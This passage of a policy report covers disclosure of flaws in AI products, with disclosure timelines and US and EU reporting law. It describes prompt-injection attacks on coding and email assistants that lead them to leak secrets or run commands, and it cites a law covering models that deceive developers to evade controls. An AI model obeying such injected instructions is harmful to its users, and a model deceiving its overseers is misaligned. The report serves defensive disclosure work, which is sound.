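1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and develop a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early access. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, for example, or a security firm might write a filter.
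3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included CISA and the White House's new AI task force.
4. Once the fix and the plans are settled, the maintainers inform more distributors, hosts and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

Who gets early access depends on how much an organisation can protect others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. These criteria are similar to those in the 50-recipient example. Each participant gets only the information its job requires, which could range from attack indicators in network logs to a working demonstration. The maintainers make the final decision.

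OpenAI also says that comparable organisations should face the same criteria. This matters commercially because a security firm that can advertise protection on the first day has an advantage over a competitor that found out when the public did. Maintainers could publish the criteria in advance and, after the release, the list of organisations they told. Rejected firms could then challenge the decision before the next emergency.

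The plan leaves the hardest choices open. OpenAI asked maintainers and operators how long the disclosure window should be and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak. Under the plan, the responders would reconsider the disclosure date if attackers exploited the flaw, details leaked, a public patch revealed it or slow repairs increased the danger. They would still need to define those events precisely enough to avoid repeating the argument over Chainguard.

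The plan is for software that many products share, so it would need changes to handle a jailbreak. There may be no maintainer with authority over all the affected models, and no final patch to start the fifth stage. CERT/CC could take the maintainer's place, and the vendors could agree to publish once each of them had passed a test, or by a fixed deadline at the latest.

### The US clearinghouse

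The US government has also set up a body to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI systems find. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that choose to take part. The Treasury was to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA.

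The clearinghouse has three jobs: to coordinate scanning so that participants don't duplicate work, to find and confirm flaws, and to help decide which flaws to repair first and how to distribute the patches. Coordinating scans could save a lot of effort. If five companies scan the same software and each reports the same 40 flaws, the maintainers have to sort through 200 reports to fix those 40 flaws.

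The group that the administration announced in July includes developers of open-source AI models, according to White House cyber director Sean Cairncross, though Claims Journal reported that he did not name them. Their inclusion makes the group broader than the Frontier Model Forum.

The order sets no disclosure window and doesn't say how soon the clearinghouse must tell a maintainer about a flaw. It also doesn't say whether the NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence as well as defending American systems, may use a flaw before it is fixed. Foreign companies and maintainers may be reluctant to take part without a written answer. A simple rule would require the clearinghouse to notify the maintainer within a few days of confirming any flaw and to record everyone who has seen it.

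It is also unclear how much the clearinghouse would help someone like Lind. The order refers to "software vulnerabilities", which would cover a bug in Tarn's code but might not cover a model that follows a stranger's instructions. She would still need another coordinator for a flaw the term doesn't cover.

### When a rumour is enough

All these arrangements assume that early recipients can be given some information without giving the flaw away. Anil Madhavapeddy, an open-source maintainer, challenged that assumption in August 2026 after a security flaw in cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for OCaml programs. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as finding that his AI agents could discover the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have exploited it well before the public patch.

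Public patches reveal even more, as Anand's React exploit showed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy as arguing for faster patching and releases, since agents can turn public clues into working exploits. Willison similarly concluded that this speed seems incompatible with how open-source projects now run embargoes.

Madhavapeddy knows this kind of code far better than most attackers, and one small library is a limited test. But Lorenc described a similar case at Chainguard. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and an advanced AI model with a basic prompt. PHP is much larger than cohttp, and the hint gave little more than the project's name.

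The hint may not have made the difference, because Chainguard might have found the flaw on any night it looked. But it gave the company a reason to look, and to keep looking if the first attempts failed. More specific hints also save time. If an agent needs an hour to search one component thoroughly and a program has 400 components, it will take about 200 hours on average to find the right one without a hint, but only one hour if somebody names the component.

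Project Zero's notices are therefore safer for large products than for small ones. Attackers who learn that an operating system has an unfixed flaw still have millions of lines of code to search, but they could find a flaw in a small library in an afternoon. For small projects, it may be better to skip the early notice, or to announce that several libraries will have security updates on the same day without saying which one has the serious flaw.

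Lind's case is different. Attackers already know that email assistants may follow hostile instructions, so they would learn fairly little from a notice that Tarn's assistant has this flaw, while Tarn's customers could turn off automatic sending the same day. If Lind had discovered a new kind of attack, others might be able to reproduce it from even a one-line description. She should then tell the model's developer first, and give other companies only the protective step until the developer has a filter running.

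## Why do agreed disclosure windows break?

Mara Lind told Tarn that she would publish after 90 days. She promised only to wait, so if she publishes then, the window has ended as announced, even if Tarn has no fix and calls it a broken promise. The window breaks if the details come out before day 90, or if day 90 passes and nobody publishes.

Embargoes on flaws in ordinary software usually hold, at least among people who use them often. Openwall, a security project, runs a private mailing list where finders warn Linux distributors about flaws, and publishes the planned and actual disclosure dates. The list received 139 reports from January to October 2026, all under embargo, and the median embargo lasted 6.7 days. At least four (about 3%) ended several days early. But the list allows a maximum of 14 days, and many of its users deal with one another every month, so a 90-day window between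 an AI company and a finder it doesn't know probably breaks more often.

### The vendor is silent or sees no flaw

On 15 December 2025 the AI security company Mindgard told Cursor that opening a malicious project in its coding tool on Windows could run an attacker's program. The flaw was in ordinary code around the model. According to the timeline in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, nobody at Cursor replied for a month. Mindgard then asked on LinkedIn for a contact, and Cursor's security chief explained that an automated invitation to the company's private bounty programme had failed.

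The programme closed the report as out of scope on 16 January, then reopened it the same day after HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, reproduced the flaw. Mindgard kept asking for updates until April but learned nothing about a fix. On 1 June it told HackerOne that it intended to publish. On 14 July, 211 days after the first report, Mindgard released the full details and advice on blocking the attack.

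Developers who opened strangers' code were at risk throughout those seven months. Cursor explained its position only after publication, in a statement to Dark Reading. According to the summary in Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor said that customers are responsible for judging which projects they open, and that those who handle untrusted ones can turn on a protective setting. Cursor also admitted that it should have told Mindgard what it had decided. Mindgard replied that the setting is off by default, that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for, and that makers of other developer tools had taken responsibility for similar flaws and fixed them.

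Mindgard has the better argument, because customers can't judge a risk that the program exposes them to without asking. But even a clear refusal in January would have been better than silence, because Mindgard would have known no fix was coming and could have warned users roughly six months sooner.

A vendor can also acknowledge a flaw and later decide not to fix it. Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter* describes a leak that the research team Phantom Labs reported to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in September 2025. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it two weeks later because of technical problems, and in late December chose to warn customers in its documentation instead. Phantom Labs at least got a definite answer, but customers who didn't reread the documentation would have missed the warning.

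Some silent vendors are overwhelmed. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reports that HackerOne paused its own bug bounty programme in March 2026, citing a "worsening imbalance" between the flaws people discover and what open-source maintainers can repair. Being overwhelmed is a good reason to take longer over a fix, but a poor reason to go six months without sending even a brief reply.

### Rehberger's month of AI bugs

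In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace the Red, mostly about flaws in AI coding assistants. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 15 products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Jules. Many of the attacks used prompt injection.

Rehberger had reported the flaws in every coding agent he reviewed to its vendor first. In Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he wrote that many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days, while others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped answering altogether. He gave dates for these four products:

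| Product | Reported in 2025 | State when he published | What the vendor had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 6 April | No news of a fix after more than 120 days | Acknowledged the report, then stopped answering |
| Cline | 29 May | Unfixed | Nobody seemed to be sorting reports |
| Windsurf | 30 May | Unfixed after about three months | Acknowledged the report, then stopped answering |
| Amazon Q Developer (one of three flaws) | 5 July | Fixed by 8 August | Planned no advisory or CVE |

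Devin's maker, Cognition, promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours and to fix confirmed flaws as quickly as possible. It acknowledged Rehberger's report within a few days, but he writes in Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* that it did not answer his questions about a fix. It also ignored his attempts to coordinate publication, according to Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. Cognition may have fixed some of the flaws without telling him. He waited a month longer than the usual 90 days before publishing.

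Windsurf had recently lost its chief executive and core team members, which may explain its silence. Because the flaws were serious and unfixed, Rehberger left the working prompts out of Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* and suggested that customers press their account managers for a fix. Windsurf later told him it would work on fixes but gave no date.

Publicity didn't make Windsurf more responsive to other finders. The security company HiddenLayer reported a separate flaw on 1 August, followed up two weeks later and still had no reply in September. It published on 17 October, according to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025). OX Security wrote to Windsurf on 12 October about outdated browser components and had also heard nothing by the time it published.

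Rehberger complained in Embrace the Red's *Cline* that nobody appeared to be handling reports sent through the Cline project's security page. On 1 January 2026 another researcher reported a flaw in the automated workflow that Cline used to sort incoming issues. The researcher got no reply to three more attempts at contact and published on 9 February. Khan notes in *Clinejection* that Cline has since removed the workflow. Cline now also has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

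Attackers probably learned more from the series about which products were weak than about new methods, since Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, described the flaws published by mid-August as "various classic prompt injection problems". Customers also learned which products were weak and could restrict what those products were allowed to do. That seems a fair trade after three or four months when the vendor had stayed silent, but it would have been a bad one if the vendor was a week from releasing a fix.

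### The vendor fixes the flaw and tells nobody

When Rehberger found a flaw in Amazon's assistant, Amazon Q Developer, AWS had no public bounty, so he sent his report to an email address he found on the product's GitHub page. AWS then asked him to use its HackerOne programme, which did not yet cover its AI products. It still fixed the flaw within 34 days, but told him it would issue no public advisory or CVE, he writes in Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*.

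Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes a second flaw, which could leak secrets from a developer's machine, as "quietly patched". A third flaw let an attacker run commands on the machine. Embrace the Red points out that AWS did not issue a CVE for it, although Microsoft had issued one for a flaw with the same effect in GitHub Copilot.

Fixing a vulnerability without announcing it does the most harm to people who haven't installed the fix. Amazon Q Developer, for example, runs as an extension on the user's computer, and a developer who sees what looks like a routine update has no reason to install it quickly. Someone whose secrets leaked before the fix also gets no warning to replace them.

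AWS (2025) eventually answered several of the posts by title in a security bulletin. It gave 17 and 29 July as the release dates for two of the fixes, which make the assistant ask for confirmation before it runs certain commands. It stressed that one group of attacks required an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file", and that another required the developer to accept a suggestion. These conditions lower the risk, but developers use coding assistants to open unfamiliar files and accept suggestions.

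The bulletin listed the versions customers needed, which an advisory could have done in July. In 2026 AWS did issue CVEs for two flaws in the same family of products, and in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* it thanked the security firm Wiz for coordinating with it. Rehberger's posts may have contributed to that change, but so may the nature of the new flaws or staff changes.

### The finder publishes early

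HiddenLayer published after 77 days and the Cline researcher after 39, both short of the conventional 90. Neither vendor had agreed to a date, so the finders departed from convention but broke no agreement. They defend this by saying they had tried repeatedly to get an answer. That is a good defence if the finder kept a dated record of each attempt, but users of Windsurf and Cline still faced the extra risk from early publication.

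Lind would have no such excuse if Tarn had answered her, agreed to 90 days and kept her informed. Publishing on day 60, perhaps to fit a conference talk, would leave Tarn's customers exposed for up to a month for the sake of publicity and give Tarn less reason to trust the next finder. If she learned on day 60 that Tarn had stopped work, she should tell Tarn and the coordinator that she wants an earlier date before she publishes.

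### An outsider publishes: Dirty Frag

An embargo binds only the people who agree to it. In the "Dirty Frag" case of May 2026, which involved no AI model, Hyunwoo Kim had found two flaws in Linux that together let anyone with a basic account on a computer take full control of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Kim privately reports the flaws to the maintainers of the kernel, the core of Linux |
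| 5 May | A fix for the first flaw appears in public source code |
| 7 May, 15:01 UTC | Kim sends details to the distributors' private list, with a five-day embargo |
| 7 May | An outsider publishes an exploit for the first flaw |
| 7 May, 18:59 UTC | Kim publishes both flaws |
| 8 May | The first flaw is fixed in new kernel releases; the second is not |

The five-day embargo had lasted just under four hours. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) called the outsider's publication a leak, and The Record reported that nobody knew who was responsible. That evening, somebody using the name SiCk gave a different account in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), posted to Openwall's public list. SiCk wrote that another researcher had publicly likened the fix to Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed a week earlier, and that SiCk had then read the fix and worked out an exploit from it. SiCk called this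 standard practice once a fix is public, denied knowing of the embargo or its date, and apologised to Kim.

Sam James (2026), another member of the list, accepted the explanation and thanked SiCk for correcting the record. He added that the case showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. The dates also support SiCk's explanation, since the fix had been public for two days before the distributors' embargo began. But the explanation covered only one of the exploits in circulation, so somebody else could still have leaked the details.

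Users of unpatched Linux systems bore the harm. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and temporary protections by 8 May, but several other distributors were still working on theirs. The second flaw was the bigger problem because, as kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) told the list that day, no released kernel contained a fix. Administrators could block the affected components, but this could break programs that needed them.

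Kim himself published the second flaw, with the distributors' agreement, saying that the embargo had already failed. That was true of the first flaw, but by his own account neither flaw gave a reliable attack alone, so he also gave attackers the second flaw they needed. He and the distributors could have announced which components to block and withheld his exploit for a few days. But naming the components would have told skilled attackers where to look, and without the exploit, defenders would have had a harder time testing their protections.

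How much damage followed is unclear. By 11 May Microsoft had seen limited attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. Kim later wrote that the 5 May patch had accidentally opened another route of attack, which stayed open for about nine days (quoted in Schaumann, 2026). The people who published that flaw disagreed about which versions it affected. Breaking the embargo can't have caused the flaw, because the patch was already public.

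An outsider could not do the same to Tarn, because nobody else can read its fixes. Open-source assistants such as Cline are as exposed as Linux. Their maintainers should warn the people who need to prepare, either before publishing a fix or at the same time.

### Attackers are already using the flaw

Once attackers know about a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps their victims from defending themselves, so Anthropic and Google have shorter disclosure timetables for such flaws. Vendors may object that publication attracts more attackers, and it often does. Somebody published an exploit for Copy Fail on 29 April 2026, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws two days later. Vendors therefore have a fair case for withholding the exploit, but a weak one for withholding the warning and the indicators that victims need to search their logs.

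People can also disagree about whether attacks have begun. Microsoft's evidence in May was consistent with two different flaws, and the PHP maintainers argued with Chainguard over whether probing counted as an attack. The vendor of a hosted assistant has the best logs and the strongest motive to conclude that they show no attack. If one of Tarn's customers finds a hostile email on day 45, an anonymous report to the coordinator may be the only outside evidence Lind gets.

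Embargoes can end very quickly in such cases. In October 2026, the distributors' list received a report of a compromise at eMudhra, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The proposed embargo was 14 days, but it ended in less than one. Openwall's record gives no reason, but a long delay would have left everyone else trusting the compromised certificates.

### The deadline passes and nobody publishes

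Disclosure can also come later than agreed. When Anthropic announced its shorter windows on 16 November 2026, it also said that some high- and critical-severity flaws were past its existing 90-day limit and still unpublished. It gave the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the reports, so these flaws will have been private for at least 120 days. Anthropic did not say how many there were or why it had missed the deadline.

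The delay gives maintainers more time, but their users keep running software with a serious flaw they don't know about. It is also awkward for Anthropic, which shortened its disclosure windows because it sees rediscovery becoming more common. If that's right, the oldest unpublished flaws are among the most urgent.

Publishing them all on 16 November would still have been a mistake. Maintainers who had seen the deadline pass without consequences could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic would keep waiting, and some might have been close to a fix. A final, firm 30-day limit is a sensible solution, but maintainers have now seen that the date can move, so the limit will put pressure on them only if Anthropic keeps to it.

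Embargoes on Openwall's list also overrun. One Linux flaw, due for publication on 31 March 2026, did not reach the public list until 7 May, almost 50 days after the private report. The year's longest embargo lasted 58 days, and somebody had asked for 90. It covered a report that was described as "AI slop" in the public post that ended the embargo. A report that nobody has properly checked can sit in the queue for weeks, and so can a real flaw that nobody has time to fix.

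### Papers published with no notice at all

For years, academics who attacked machine-learning models usually published without warning any vendor, so there was no agreed disclosure window to break. In 2020, Spring and colleagues, two of whom worked at CERT/CC, found no clear line of communication between these researchers and the people who ran such systems. They cited a count of more than 1,900 papers on the subject since 2014. CERT/CC had published only one note about a flaw in a machine-learning algorithm.

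One can reasonably argue that this did no harm. Many papers studied attacks that were easy to analyse mathematically but unlikely in practice, such as tiny changes to an image. Spring and colleagues point out that an attacker who can alter a file at all can usually alter as much of it as they like, so a limit on the size of the change makes little sense outside the laboratory. Researchers often had no particular vendor to tell, because the weakness came from a training method that everyone used. Nobody knew how to fix it, so waiting 90 days for a repair would have delayed the research that might produce one.

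The argument works well for a new attack on a model that exists only in a university laboratory, but it is weaker once companies build products on the same methods. Spring and colleagues give the example of stickers on stop signs, which became a security problem for machine learning only when self-driving cars arrived. A paper can be harmless when published but useful to an attacker five years later. Advance notice would rarely have prevented that, but a way to reach the people building the cars would have helped.

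Researchers often had inside access to the models they attacked, but the academic surveys Spring and colleagues reviewed found that outsiders could attack a model just by sending it inputs and watching the answers. An attack developed on a laboratory model could therefore matter to a company that kept its model secret.

The argument fails for attacks on a named, working service. When Carlini and colleagues warned companies that outsiders could copy part of their models, Google and OpenAI restricted their interfaces before the paper appeared. Publishing without notice would have lost that protection for no benefit. So a researcher can publish a general attack on machine learning at once, but if they have made it work on a company's product, they should tell the company first, even if a complete fix seems impossible.

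### Short of publishing everything

Suppose Tarn stops answering Lind on day 20. Lind should first involve a coordinator rather than wait indefinitely or release her emails. One coordinator, CERT/CC, got OpenAI to respond to a finder the company had not answered. A bounty platform is a weaker substitute because it works for the vendor. HackerOne reproduced Mindgard's attack and passed Mindgard's messages to Cursor, but could not make Cursor reply.

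If the coordinator also fails, Lind can publish a warning without the details. Rehberger's Windsurf post is a good model. He named the product, demonstrated the harm on video and explained why he was publishing, but removed the prompts. He did identify the features involved, so a skilled attacker could probably have rebuilt the attack, but nobody could copy a prompt from the post. Withholding details works less well for a flaw as simple as Cursor's, because explaining it in one sentence reveals nearly all of it.

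Lind could also publish the defence first. Rehberger advised restricting Devin's internet access by default, which protects against many attacks and reveals little about any one of them. Mindgard could have told people in February to open unfamiliar projects only on an isolated machine. Lind can tell Tarn's customers to turn off automatic sending and explain why later. Some of them will ignore unexplained advice, so she should at least state how serious the harm could be.

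Before publishing any of this, Lind should send Tarn the text and the date. Cursor didn't answer Mindgard's June notice, and Windsurf contacted Rehberger only after his post was out, so she shouldn't expect much. But she loses nothing by giving notice, and Tarn may correct a mistake in the advice before thousands of people follow it.

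## What do laws protect, and what deadlines do they set?

The insurer wants to know whether anyone could sue it for warning other companies. Tarn may have to tell an authority about an attack within a day, long before it tells the public. Lind needs to know whether the law allows her to publish. No single law covers all three situations, and the rules vary by country.

### The US law on sharing indicators

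In the United States, the insurer would rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which is separate from the agency called CISA. The Act allows but does not require companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as filter rules, with one another and with the government.

The definition of an indicator covers information needed to describe or identify, among other things, an attacker's reconnaissance, a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attack, or the harm an incident caused. A malicious server's address qualifies, and so could Lind's report, because it describes a vulnerability.

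A company that follows the rules of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a defence if someone sues it for sharing. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, but the Act does not let them fix prices or swap customer lists. Federal and state public-records laws do not apply to the shared information. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) adds that the Act preserves legal privilege and limits what regulators can do with the information.

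The protection covers the warning but not the attack behind it, so the insurer's clients could still sue over their leaked mail. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) notes that the Act authorises some sharing that its liability protection does not cover. For example, the insurer could lawfully email an indicator straight to the FBI, but it might not get the protection it would have had through CISA's own channel.

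Before sharing, the insurer must remove information that it knows identifies a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. It would have to remove an employee's name from the hostile email, for example, but could keep the attacker's address. This duty protects individuals and does not hide the insurer's name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act.

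### Does a hostile prompt count as an indicator?

The Act does not mention AI, and CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that AI-related information is protected only if it meets the general definitions. An indicator must relate to a cybersecurity threat, which the law defines as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. The definition excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service.

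The table applies these definitions to four kinds of AI attack. No court appears to have settled any of them.

| Information shared | How well it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile email that makes an assistant leak mail | Well | An outsider gets at private data without permission |
| Poisoned training data | Well if the attacker broke into the developer's systems, less well if the attacker posted it on a public website | Anyone may publish a web page, even a misleading one |
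| Jailbreak that produces dangerous advice | Poorly | The system's own data may be safe, and the user may only have broken the terms of service |
| Accounts used to copy a model | Uncertain | The accounts may be fraudulent, but they receive answers the service normally sells |

A developer could argue that a model's safeguards are security controls and that a jailbreak is a way to defeat them. But the law describes security controls as protecting a system and its data, while a filter against weapons advice mainly protects people outside the system. The argument is stronger for a jailbreak that also exposes another customer's files.

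Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, made a similar point in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He said one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from new ones for things like distillation attacks. A shared list of accounts suspected of copying models poses another problem because it may closely resemble the customer lists that the antitrust exemption excludes.

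Sharing information that falls outside the Act is not necessarily illegal, but the developer has to rely on ordinary law. The Frontier Model Forum's members already do this in part through their own antitrust safeguards. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to cause problems. This policy statement is reassuring but gives less certainty than a statute.

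Several proposals would provide that certainty. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests using the Act's antitrust exemption as a model for a new one covering AI safety. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the Department of Homeland Security set up a safe harbour for sharing attacks specific to machine learning, because existing antitrust protections may not cover attacks such as data poisoning. Changing the Act's definitions would probably be simpler, since companies already have procedures for following the Act. The House renewal bill of September 2025 would make relatively minor changes to address AI, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025).

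### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress passed the Act for ten years and has since kept it going with short extensions, usually attached to bills that fund the government.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
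| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The dates of the lapses come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which takes them from CISA's guidance. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported the third extension. On 8 December, three days before the Act was due to expire again, the House introduced a stopgap bill that would extend it once more and fund the government until 19 March 2027. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) makes clear that the bill still had to pass.

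Few people in Congress object to the Act itself. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, wants a ten-year renewal and accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency. Only the House version of the annual defence bill, not the Senate's, contains a ten-year extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The Trump administration has also asked for a simple extension.

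A long renewal looks more likely in 2027, when Democrats will control the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's original ten-year bill, to lead the committee.

The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. During the first one, CISA's Nick Andersen said sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025), and the Department of Homeland Security said it would keep its sharing platform running. Daniel hasn't seen much change either, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The Congressional Research Service, however, warns that private exchange and the market for security services "may collapse" without the Act's authorisations.

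Both could be right. Companies may keep sharing through a six-week gap if they expect Congress to renew the law, and stop if they think it has lapsed permanently. Neither Andersen nor Daniel gave counts of what companies shared, and such counts would miss companies that decided not to join. For AI, the potential newcomers matter most because many of the companies that should be sharing have barely begun. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, lists insufficient data sharing among the main challenges experts raised. Bureaucracy Times adds that those experts blamed uncertainty about liability for much of the reluctance to share information about AI tools.

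### Meetings between companies and officials

Companies can send indicators by computer, but they usually need to meet to discuss a flaw that affects a whole industry. US law generally requires groups that advise the federal government to announce their meetings and open them to the public, which could expose an unfixed flaw to attackers. Starting in 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let companies and officials meet without following those rules. The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025.

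The 2015 Act still protected the indicators, and officials could still talk to one company at a time. But industry groups lost their standard legal basis for closed joint discussions, so their lawyers had more reason to advise them against taking part. In early 2026 the department was preparing a replacement called ANCHOR, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience. Bodies that convene AI developers and infrastructure operators, such as the US clearinghouse, face the same problem whenever they want joint advice from their members.

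### Duties to report to an authority

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the tightest deadlines for software sold in Europe. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027. Once a manufacturer has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product, it must report the flaw. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. Manufacturers send both kinds of report through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

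| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, flaws | A flaw that attackers are exploiting | Early warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation |
| Cyber Resilience Act, incidents | A severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death or major damage | Usually 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
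| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, including the remote computing they need to work. It would normally cover a coding assistant that people install, along with the servers its maker runs for it, but generally not a chatbot that people only use through a website. The Act therefore probably covers Tarn's assistant if it is part of an email app that Tarn sells, but probably not if Tarn only offers a web page. Whether the Act covers the rented model is less clear, because it applies to remote computing that the manufacturer designed or had someone design under its responsibility.

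Services outside that Act may still fall under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important organisations. It requires cloud providers, among others, to report significant incidents within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours and normally send a final report within a month. A flaw that has not caused an incident does not trigger this duty.

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, but not ordinary email assistants. Its high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for most such uses, and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The incident duty would have little practical effect while those rules are delayed.

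The separate duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines for a developer's first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would normally not require a report.

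California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines critical safety incidents to include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. They also include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public-records law. The threshold is based on the amount of computation, so a developer that trains more efficiently could build an equally capable model that the law does not cover.

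A 2022 US law will also require critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The detailed rule missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

None of these EU or US duties covers Lind's flaw on the day she reports it. The flaw is serious, but nobody has exploited it or been hurt by it. Tarn can therefore fix it privately without telling any authority, unless a contract or another law requires disclosure.

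### A 24-hour duty inside a 90-day window

Telling an authority about a flaw is different from publishing it. Suppose Tarn sells its assistant as an app in the EU, and the insurer sends Tarn the hostile email on day 45.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lind reports the flaw to Tarn |
| 45 | Tarn receives reliable evidence of an attack |
| 46 | Early warning due |
| 48 | Fuller notification due |
| 60 | Tarn releases a fix |
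| 74 | Final report due |
| 90 | Lind and Tarn publish |

All three reports go to the authorities before day 90, and none makes the flaw public. Lind and Tarn should write an exception for these reports into any embargo, so that Tarn can obey the law without breaking the agreement.

The original date may still be hard to keep. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to tell affected users about an exploited flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If Tarn warns 50,000 customers on day 47, other attackers will soon hear of it, even if the warning leaves out the hostile text.

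The duty also gives governments a collection of unfixed flaws. In October 2023 dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter, warning that intelligence agencies could misuse the reports and that thieves would want to steal them. The final law limits the duty to flaws already under attack and lets the receiving response team delay passing a report to other countries for security reasons. These limits meet part of the objection, but a leak could still expose a flaw to attackers who did not know about it.

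### May the finder publish?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule on how long people who find a flaw must wait before publishing it. Their legal risk comes mostly from how they found the flaw. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

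Lind is in a fairly strong position because she tested Tarn's assistant with her own accounts. Sending the hostile email to a stranger and reading the mail that came back would look much more like a crime, even if she reported it the same afternoon. Someone who types a jailbreak into their own account has permission to use the service, though not in that way, and is more likely to face a ban or a breach-of-contract claim than criminal charges. A vendor's contractual safe harbour helps against bans and contract claims, but it cannot prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

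US copyright law is another concern for researchers because it restricts bypassing technical protections, though it has an exemption for security research. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption that would clearly cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it, partly because it thought the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control of their own services. That reasoning may reassure researchers who fear a copyright claim, but companies can still ban their accounts.

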